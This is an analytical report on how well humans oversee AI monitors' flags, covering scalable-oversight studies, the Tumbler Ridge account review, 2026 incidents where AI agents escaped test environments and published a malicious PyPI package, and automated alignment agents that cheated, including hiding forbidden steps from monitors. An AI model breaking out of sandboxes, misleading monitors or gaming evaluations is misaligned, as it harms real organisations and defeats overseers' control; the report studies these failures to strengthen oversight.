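Google DeepMind researchers had more success by changing what the AI showed people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker could break a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, explain its reasoning and give a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people and compared these groups with one that had no help.

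The comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure. The AI was right on only about 60% of these, so people had good reason not to defer to it.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Large improvement | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Verdict and confidence score | Improvement | Significantly worse |
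| Search results and quoted evidence | Improvement, from 71% to 79% | No significant change (62% to 64%) |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quoted evidence improved accuracy overall. The fuller explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. People may have ignored the debates. A monitor that gives its reasons and a confidence score may therefore seem more helpful to reviewers but make them less able to correct its mistakes, whereas quotations let them draw their own conclusions.

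When the researchers later ran the test with a more practised pool of raters, the accuracy of those working alone had risen from 75% to 83% across all the sentences. Evidence, previously the best format, no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than they were without help. An operator would have to repeat this kind of test as its reviewers gained experience.

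*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on a task closer to everyday office work. Courts must check certain legal requirements before ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Compared with people who had no assistant, people with an AI assistant that gave recommendations and cited the case documents made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching through documents. These results show that the assistant was useful, but a reviewer who accepted every recommendation from an accurate assistant could produce the same gains.

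### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Reviewers are more likely to improve on the AI where the AI is weak. Jain and colleagues used this to decide who should judge each sentence. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. If that share was above 62%, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority vote of several people.

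The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and giving 280 of them to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When people also had the quoted evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, clearly better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably inflates it slightly.

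The split also makes it clear that the AI decides 85% of the cases and people decide the other 15%, so it doesn't suggest that a person reviewed everything. But people never see the mistakes the AI makes when it is confident. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person checked.

This approach has not worked as well elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions about science, long documents and deception, with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to tell a gain of that size from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so it couldn't be used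 to pick out the cases that needed a person.

### Safety judgements in 2026

The largest recent experiment, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), uses material much closer to what an AI monitor reads, including deceptive conversations and unsafe plans by AI agents. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer of three people on each item. Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

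The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's answers with those the same model gave alone. The middle column is calculated from the published figures.

| | Model's wrong answers that people got right | Model's right answers that people got wrong | People's overall accuracy |
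|---|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 36.7% | about 24% | 62.5% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | about 16% | 61.7% |
| No help (compared with Gemini) | 36.2% | about 22% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 21.8% | about 11% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help were right far less often when the model was wrong. With Sonnet's help, the gap between the first two columns shrank from about 13 percentage points to 4. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the help was harmless. On detailed unsafe plans, people without help were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the two groups with help. The groups with help missed more of the dangerous cases, even though they did better on the safe ones.

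The researchers did not treat the difference between the groups as proof that the help caused it. Also, for some questions, the models working alone could search the web while the assistants couldn't, so the model's own answer was not always the advice people saw. But the details suggest that people relied on what the assistants showed them. On one test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. On another test, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly checking its work.

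Splitting a task can also leave out the question that matters. When Xu and colleagues had a model do this with conversations that might contain deception, it produced questions about the topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People's accuracy at detecting deception did not improve.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a computer could choose between a person's answer and an AI's, using 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human or AI answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two. People had something to add, but these rules couldn't reliably identify in advance when to use their answers.

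### Debate and consultancy

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the best-known attempt to help people judge questions that are too hard for them. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%.

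Early results depended on the setup. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but success in all four games declined as the AI being overseen became stronger.

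Open consultancy, a version in which the AI chooses which answer to defend, is a closer match to an ordinary monitor, which argues for its own verdict and isn't wrong half the time. It is also much harder to beat, because deferring to a good AI works well. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

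The newest human experiment is more encouraging about debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on claims about little-known science and technology, and made sure that about half started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With consultancy, accuracy stayed roughly the same (51% before and 49% after). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

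These people changed their minds in the right direction, which ratifying reviewers would not do. But 58% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 as weaker judges on the same kind of claims, and both were right about 85% of the time before reading any debate. People would have done much better by deferring to either model. This doesn't make debate useless, because it is intended for cases where nobody yet knows whether to trust the model. But it has not yet let ordinary people judge these claims as well as AI can.

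### When reviewed verdicts become labels

Developers often store reviewers' verdicts as labels, the answers they treat as correct when they train the next monitor or measure how well it works. If reviewers just confirm the monitor's flags, the labels mostly repeat the monitor's own output, and the monitor will look accurate when compared with them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this effect can be. They asked crowdworkers to label 200 quotations from conversations about COVID vaccination in New York, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each quotation, and the majority decided which themes applied. Some groups worked without AI help, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of GPT-4's labels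 that matched the human ones with the share of human labels that GPT-4 also gave.

GPT-4 scored 0.47 when its labels were compared with those of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 with those of people who had reviewed its suggestions. GPT-4's labels for the quotations were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from changes in the people's answers. Having five reviewers did not prevent this, because all five saw the same suggestions. In the group that saw the suggestions already highlighted, all five people agreed on 38% of GPT-4's labels, up from 8% without help, and that increase could easily be mistaken for a sign of quality.

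The task was subjective and the crowdworkers had not agreed very well with each other, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements, but the higher score can't show whether they were. Schroeder and colleagues also found that one theme, people basing their decision on data, went from 4 quotations to 19 once reviewers saw the suggestions. A researcher using the labels made with those suggestions would have reached a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

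The effect can build up when an operator trains each monitor on reviewed flags from the last. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 flags, of which 800 are right, 50 are obviously wrong and 150 are subtly wrong. Reviewers overturn the 50 obvious mistakes and uphold everything else. The operator now has 950 sessions labelled as harmful, including 150 harmless ones. A new monitor trained on these labels learns to avoid the obvious mistakes, but it also learns that the subtle ones are correct and makes more of them. Three rounds might go like this:

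| | First monitor | Second monitor | Third monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 800 | 780 | 750 |
| Obviously wrong flags, overturned | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Subtly wrong flags, upheld | 150 | 200 | 245 |
| Measured precision (share upheld) | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| True precision | 80% | 78% | 75% |

The operator sees reviewers agreeing with the monitor more often, while the monitor gets worse. Missed cases can cause a similar problem. If the operator treats every unflagged session as harmless, the next monitor learns to ignore the harmful sessions the last one missed.

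Training on reviewed flags can also improve a monitor. If the second monitor had dropped the 50 obvious mistakes and changed nothing else, its true precision would have risen to 84%. But the reviewers would then have upheld every flag, and measured precision would have risen to 100%, so the measured figure goes up whether the monitor improves or deteriorates.

The same risk applies when people's ratings are used to train the model they are rating. Shi and colleagues warn that if AI help leads people to repeat the AI's errors, their feedback may reward wrong or unsafe behaviour. A model in training can also learn what persuades its judge. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another study they cite, models trained with debate were less prone to exploit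 flaws in the reward than models given standard training on AI feedback.

Blind second readings can show whether a monitor is improving or deteriorating. In the example, if accurate blind readers checked 100 upheld flags from each round, they would find about 16 harmless sessions in the first round and 25 in the third.

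## Incident triage: flags on user accounts and AI agents

In most scalable oversight experiments, the reviewer only judges whether the AI is right. Incident triage often involves several decisions about the same case, such as whether to investigate, close an account, call the police or halt an agent. A flag can settle one of these decisions and leave another to people. This happened in a 2025 case at OpenAI that preceded a mass shooting in Canada.

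### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios involving gun violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that an automated system had detected the account and the company had then sent it to human review (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police.

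About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw the messages as warnings of possible real violence and urged senior managers to do so. A company spokeswoman told the newspaper that the activity did not meet the bar for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary likewise wrote that OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning at the time.

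On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and wounded at least 25. Police identified the suspect as the 18-year-old holder of the banned account. Those killed were the suspect's mother and stepbrother, who died at home, and six people at the local secondary school, five of them children. The suspect died at the scene, apparently from a self-inflicted wound.

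After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the suspect had used a second ChatGPT account and reported it to the police. The company's system for recognising banned users who returned had not detected the account.

The victims and their families have sued. Seven cases began in April, and teachers, students and a principal filed more in a California federal court on 2 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended a referral, and that company leaders vetoed it to protect OpenAI's reputation. They also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)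 reports that OpenAI denies the claims. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has publicly apologised for the company's failure to report the account.

The government of British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September, arguing that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general also says OpenAI has refused to give the province the suspect's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

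The two sides agree that the system detected the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI closed it without calling the police, but they disagree about who made the final decision and why.

### One flag, several decisions

The flag brought the user's account to the reviewers' attention, and nothing in O'Leary's description suggests that anyone would have looked at it otherwise. But the flag did not determine whether OpenAI called the police. Staff argued for both outcomes, and the company chose not to call. People made that decision, though the sides disagree about which people.

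The ban is harder to classify. Reviewers agreed with the flag enough to close the account, possibly after reading the conversations closely. But one correct ban doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong flag.

An operator therefore has to apply the test to each action separately. Suppose an AI monitor flags 1,000 accounts for violent content, and 100 of those flags are wrong because the users were writing fiction. Reviewers ban 960 accounts, including those of 95 of the fiction writers, and refer 10 accounts to the police.

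| | Ban | Police referral |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts acted on | 960 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Flagged accounts not acted on | 4% | 99% |
| Is the flag decisive in practice? | Yes, since reviewers also ban 95% of wrongly flagged users | No |

People almost never overrule the monitor on bans and almost always decline to go further, so averaging the two percentages would wrongly suggest that they overrule it about half the time.

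Whether a flag is correct can also depend on the action it is used to support. A flag may correctly identify a violation of the rules on violent content but be far too weak to justify sending police to someone's home. To measure error sensitivity for police referrals, an auditor needs planted cases where it is known whether a referral is justified. Cases that test only whether reviewers recognise a rule violation are not enough.

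The attack doesn't by itself show that the reviewers misread the evidence in June, because other users may write similar things and never hurt anyone. If 10,000 accounts a year fit the same description and two of their users go on to attack someone, referring all of them would give the police 5,000 names for each attacker. The actual rate could be much higher or lower, and O'Leary's letter contains no figures for estimating it.

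O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under its current criteria. The company had made these more flexible because a user planning imminent violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. This suggests the old criteria were too narrow, even if reviewers applied them carefully. The lawsuits instead allege that the safety team recognised the danger and its superiors overruled it.

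OpenAI had begun refining its criteria "several months" before the letter, so it may have loosened them before the attack. O'Leary does not mention anyone rechecking closed cases. If nobody did, the June decision may have stood for some time after the company abandoned the standard used to make it.

### Pressure to refer more cases

After Tumbler Ridge, a reviewer at any AI company has an obvious reason to fear a missed referral more than an unnecessary one. In the blame calculation described earlier, a reviewer who expects 99 times as much blame for wrongly dismissing a flag as for wrongly upholding it will dismiss only the flags they think are less than 1% likely to be right. If nearly all flagged accounts carry more than a 1% risk, that reviewer will refer nearly all of them, even after reading every conversation and estimating the danger accurately, so the flag will in effect decide referrals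 too.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. Lowering those thresholds would send reviewers more accounts, with less time for each unless the company hired more people. If reviewers refer almost every account they receive to the police, the detection threshold becomes the threshold for calling the police, although whoever set it may have been thinking only about which accounts to review.

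Anthropic has faced a milder version of this problem. After finding that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments, it began tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. That should reduce wrong dismissals, but it will also make reviewers uphold more wrong flags unless the flags become more accurate. The company expects to work with the people who build the environments to make its monitoring more precise.

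However, looser referral criteria don't necessarily weaken the reviewer's role. If the old rule effectively required a named target and a date, reviewers could do little when they sensed danger but had neither, and the new rule gives them more discretion. OpenAI has also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases, which could make reviewers better at distinguishing dangerous users from people writing fiction.

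A higher referral rate could mean that reviewers have more control or less. Suppose they used to refer 20% of the truly dangerous accounts they saw and 1% of the harmless ones. If they now refer 80% and 5%, the gap has grown from 19 to 75 percentage points, and reviewers have more control. If they now refer 95% and 90%, the gap has shrunk to 5 points, and the flag decides most cases. An operator could tell which has happened by adding harmless accounts with convincing flags to the queue and measuring how often reviewers refer them, stopping any such referral before it reaches the police.

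The police then have to decide for themselves, and they may see only the messages the company sends. An officer warned by a large AI company about a possible attack would also find it hard to do nothing. If the company's review is weak, an AI monitor's flag could therefore lead to a police visit after two separate people have formally approved it.

### What detected the 2026 cyber-test incidents

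The monitor's timing matters even more in incidents involving AI agents, because a reviewer can't halt a run that has already finished. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In three incidents, Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that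 day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. An outside system did catch part of one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security software removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. The removal did not lead anyone to Claude, and Anthropic learned of the package only through its July search.

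Anthropic first described this search as a review of 141,006 test runs. In a later assessment, it explained that it had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A scan of the missed transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January.

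Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. People could hardly have done this review, since at ten minutes per transcript it would have taken one person working full time more than 700 years. But unless people also checked a good sample of the transcripts Claude cleared, the conclusion that there were no other incidents as serious depends mainly on Claude's review.

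| Incident | What first detected it | Who confirmed it | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic, working with Irregular, the firm that built the tests | Up to about three months |
| A fourth break-in, in January | A scan of transcripts that the first search had missed | Anthropic | About seven months |
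| An OpenAI agent's unauthorised internet use on 20 September | A live monitor | OpenAI | 15 minutes |

In the first two rows, the same company ran the models, searched the records and judged how serious the results were. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic has withheld the names of the affected organisations and said in July that it would release only one transcript, lightly redacted, to protect them. Its July account also leaves out how many of the 141,006 runs a person read.

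AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August. During one of AISI's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which AISI had deliberately let it access. Anthropic's brief description of the incident doesn't cover what alerted AISI's staff or how they confirmed what had happened.

### When the suspect writes the evidence

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Other monitors read a model's written reasoning after a run, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

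Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In its later assessment, the company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

Its researchers changed their view after rerunning Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

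A triage reviewer with ten minutes and a summary could not have done any of this. If the summary had repeated the model's claim that it was in a simulation, the reviewer would probably have accepted it for the same reason the monitor did. A raw record of network connections would have helped more than a longer extract of the model's reasoning, because the model did not write the record.

### Who may halt an agent, and how fast

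After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a time limit for people to overrule its monitors. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitor that finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary raises a top-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an immediate halt at that point, but in OpenAI's wording the pause still depends on people.

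This procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. Suppose monitors raise 100 top-priority alerts, 90 of them false, and staff never clear a real problem. If staff can prove half of the false alarms harmless in time, they let 45 runs continue and pause 55, including the 10 with real problems. If the cases are so complicated that staff can clear only nine false alarms, they pause 91 runs. Error sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.1 even though staff are just as careful, and the flag decides nearly every case.

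That may be a sensible arrangement. OpenAI chose it openly, so it isn't de facto delegation, and staff can resume a paused run once they understand what happened. A wrong pause mainly wastes computing time and delays research. A wrong police referral is much harder to undo, so a rule that favours the flag makes more sense for halting agents than for reporting users.

The rule is only useful if the pause works. In the 20 September incident mentioned earlier, an OpenAI run continued for two and a half hours after the flag. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours beyond it. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped all use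 of its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems.

By November, OpenAI had a faster way to carry out a halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs using OpenAI's models across its research infrastructure and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to update.

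Both people and the monitor can halt a job. Depending on how serious the risk looks, the monitor either raises an alert or pauses the job directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. One of them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, so a job can stop without a flag or a human order.

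When a person has to decide, the 35-second halt is a small part of the total response time. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to investigate. That allows an agent about an hour before it is stopped, and making the halt instant would shorten this by less than 1%.

When the monitor pauses the job directly, the person has no time to prevent the halt and instead decides whether to restart the job. An auditor can measure error sensitivity at that point by comparing how often staff restart jobs after wrong halts and after right ones. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a similar sequence, in which the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

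People also see only what the earlier stages pass on. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response, from probes to an automated investigation. If each layer passed on 90% of the real problems it received, only about 66% would reach a person. OpenAI has extended this monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The monitors can now catch more incidents, but the automated layers also close more cases without a person seeing them.

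### Flags that wait for someone to act

AI systems also search software for security flaws, and each flaw they report is a flag that somebody has to confirm and fix. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI lets defenders find and fix flaws at a previously impossible scale. It also lists underfunded maintenance among the cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades. Faster searching doesn't give maintainers more time to check the results.

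When reports arrive faster than people can handle them, the backlog grows steadily:

backlog = (reports per week − reports handled per week) × number of weeks

Suppose an AI system reports 500 possible flaws a week in a group of widely used programs, and the maintainers can check and fix 100. After 12 weeks, 4,800 reports are waiting. Even if no more arrived, clearing them would take another 48 weeks.

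The maintainers would naturally start with the reports that the AI rates most severe. If new reports keep arriving at the same rate, they will handle roughly the top fifth and never reach the rest. Even if they reject every false report in that fifth and fix every real flaw, giving them an error sensitivity of 1, the other four-fifths will go unreviewed because of the AI's severity rating. A dangerous flaw that the AI rated as minor would stay unfixed.

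What happens to an unread flag depends on the type of case. If nobody reads a flag about a violent user, nobody calls the police. If nobody can clear a top-priority alert about an OpenAI agent, staff are supposed to pause the run. An operator can change either default by rewriting a procedure, but if nobody reads a report of a software flaw, the program stays open to attack until somebody writes and installs a fix.

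## Automated alignment research: AI that checks AI

In incident triage, a person usually has a formal say in the outcome, even if it comes too late or has little effect. Automated alignment research can run for days without anyone having such a say. In an August 2026 study from Anthropic, AI agents proposed ways to fix misbehaving models, other AI systems checked the proposals, and a program ranked the results.

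In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten alignment failures, which are ways a model can act against its developers' intentions. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train the problem out of a small open model.

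### What decides at each gate

An agent starts from other agents' survey of earlier research. It chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before any results exist, so the explanation can't be adjusted to fit them. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, then reads the code. It approves the method only if the training data contains nothing from the benchmarks and nothing written by the agent or a larger model. Another monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ materially or the paper omits something needed to repeat the experiment.

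Approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits anything, the method needs approval again, and a separate evaluator program refuses to score any method without it. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes, and the evaluator then runs three to five benchmarks for the failure in question. For each one, it calculates how much of the gap to a perfect score the method has closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

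The evaluator combines these shares with a geometric mean. Shares of 80%, 50% and 20% give about 43%, the cube root of their product, but if any share is zero, the total is zero. A method therefore can't get a top score by doing well on only one benchmark. The evaluator also disqualifies a method if training has made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

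After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the agents' trajectories, the full records of their actions and written reasoning. It gives each chunk a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and a single 4 is enough to flag the whole trajectory. Opus 4.8 then reads the flagged trajectory in full and decides whether the agent cheated.

| Gate | What decides | What people had fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method to try | An Opus 4.8 agent | The failure to fix and the agent's instructions |
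| Approving the code | An Opus 4.8 monitor | The rules on training data |
| Comparing the code with the paper | Another AI monitor | What the paper must contain |
| Admitting the method for scoring | The evaluator program | The ban on unapproved code |
| Protecting general ability | Three capability tests | How large a drop to tolerate |
| Ranking the methods | Benchmark scores | The benchmarks and the formula |
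| Choosing a method for further tests | The score on a benchmark hidden from the agents | The selection rule |
| Flagging a trajectory for cheating | Sonnet 5 | The definition of cheating and the threshold |
| Confirming the flag | Opus 4.8 | The decision to use a second AI reader |

No person decides at any of these gates, so a confirmed flag is decisive by design. The researchers chose this arrangement openly and published it, so it isn't de facto delegation. But the results are only as good as the AI checks and the choices in the right-hand column.

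### The 39 cases of cheating

The study produced 1,601 methods. The monitoring identified cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those. In 26 cases, the agent re-ran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor that approves methods. A few cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became the method that the researchers reported.

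All 39 are verdicts by Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues report no human check of them. They also don't report how many trajectories Sonnet 5 initially flagged, or whether Opus 4.8 cleared any on its second reading.

Those missing numbers matter because the first reading could easily have produced many false alarms. Suppose Sonnet 5 wrongly gives a 4 to one in 200 innocent chunks, and a trajectory has 20 chunks. About 10% of honest trajectories would then be flagged, or roughly 150 across the study, and Opus 4.8 would have had to clear nearly all of them. Or Sonnet 5 might have flagged exactly 39 trajectories and Opus 4.8 confirmed every one. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities, so nobody can calculate the second reader's override rate, let alone its error sensitivity.

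A person could have checked the 39 verdicts fairly cheaply. If each took an hour, the check would have taken about a working week and cost $5,850, at the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers. A person might have disagreed with Opus 4.8 about some of the 26 re-runs, because repeating an experiment is normal scientific practice and becomes cheating only when the researcher keeps the best result and ignores the rest.

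Missed cheating is a bigger worry than false accusations, since a wrong flag in this study meant losing only one method out of 1,601. If people had read a random 100 of the 1,562 cleared trajectories and found no cheating, up to 3% of the rest could still have involved it, or about 44 cases, which is more than the monitoring caught.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to show when the model is misbehaving. The company warns that this may not be true of future models. It was already partly untrue in the PyPI incident, where monitors accepted Mythos 5's repeated written statements that it was in a simulation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the August agents weren't trying hard to evade detection, which made them easier to catch.

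The same model, Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, which adds to the uncertainty. If it doesn't classify some kind of shortcut as cheating, it may use that shortcut in a method it proposes, then fail to flag it both when reviewing the code and when checking for cheating.

### What people still decided

The researchers chose the ten failures, the models to train, the benchmarks and the rules. Human ideas for fixing the failures mattered much less. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, who could learn from about 150 scored attempts at each failure, while the people could not revise their ideas.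 But agents that started from a human idea also did no better than agents that chose their own.

But a single rule could change which method won. In two week-long runs, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in larger open models. For one of these models, GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the safety gap but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The evaluator rejected it, and the winning submission closed only 22%. The researchers had set a limit on refusals in advance because refusing more requests is the easiest way to make a model look safe. Without that limit, a less useful model would have won, and the safety scores would not have shown the problem.

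The limit also decided some very close cases. An AI model again acted as the rater, scoring unnecessary refusals from 1 to 10, and a submission failed if the lower end of its 95% interval was above the limit. For the GLM winner, the lower end and the limit were both 1.024. The winner in the other run, on Qwen2.5-72B, passed by 0.001, and Chen and colleagues point out that that verdict is subject to real measurement noise. A human reviewer might have asked for another measurement before accepting either result, but the evaluator just applied the rule.

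People also read at least some of the methods. The paper compares the winning method for deception with the best human proposal and explains how they differ. This is real review, and the short papers that agents had to write made it easier. But it happened after the scores had determined which methods were worth a person's attention.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The small open models in the main study pose little danger. Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to how a company might eventually use this research, in which an older or weaker model helps align its successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on a general index of AI ability.

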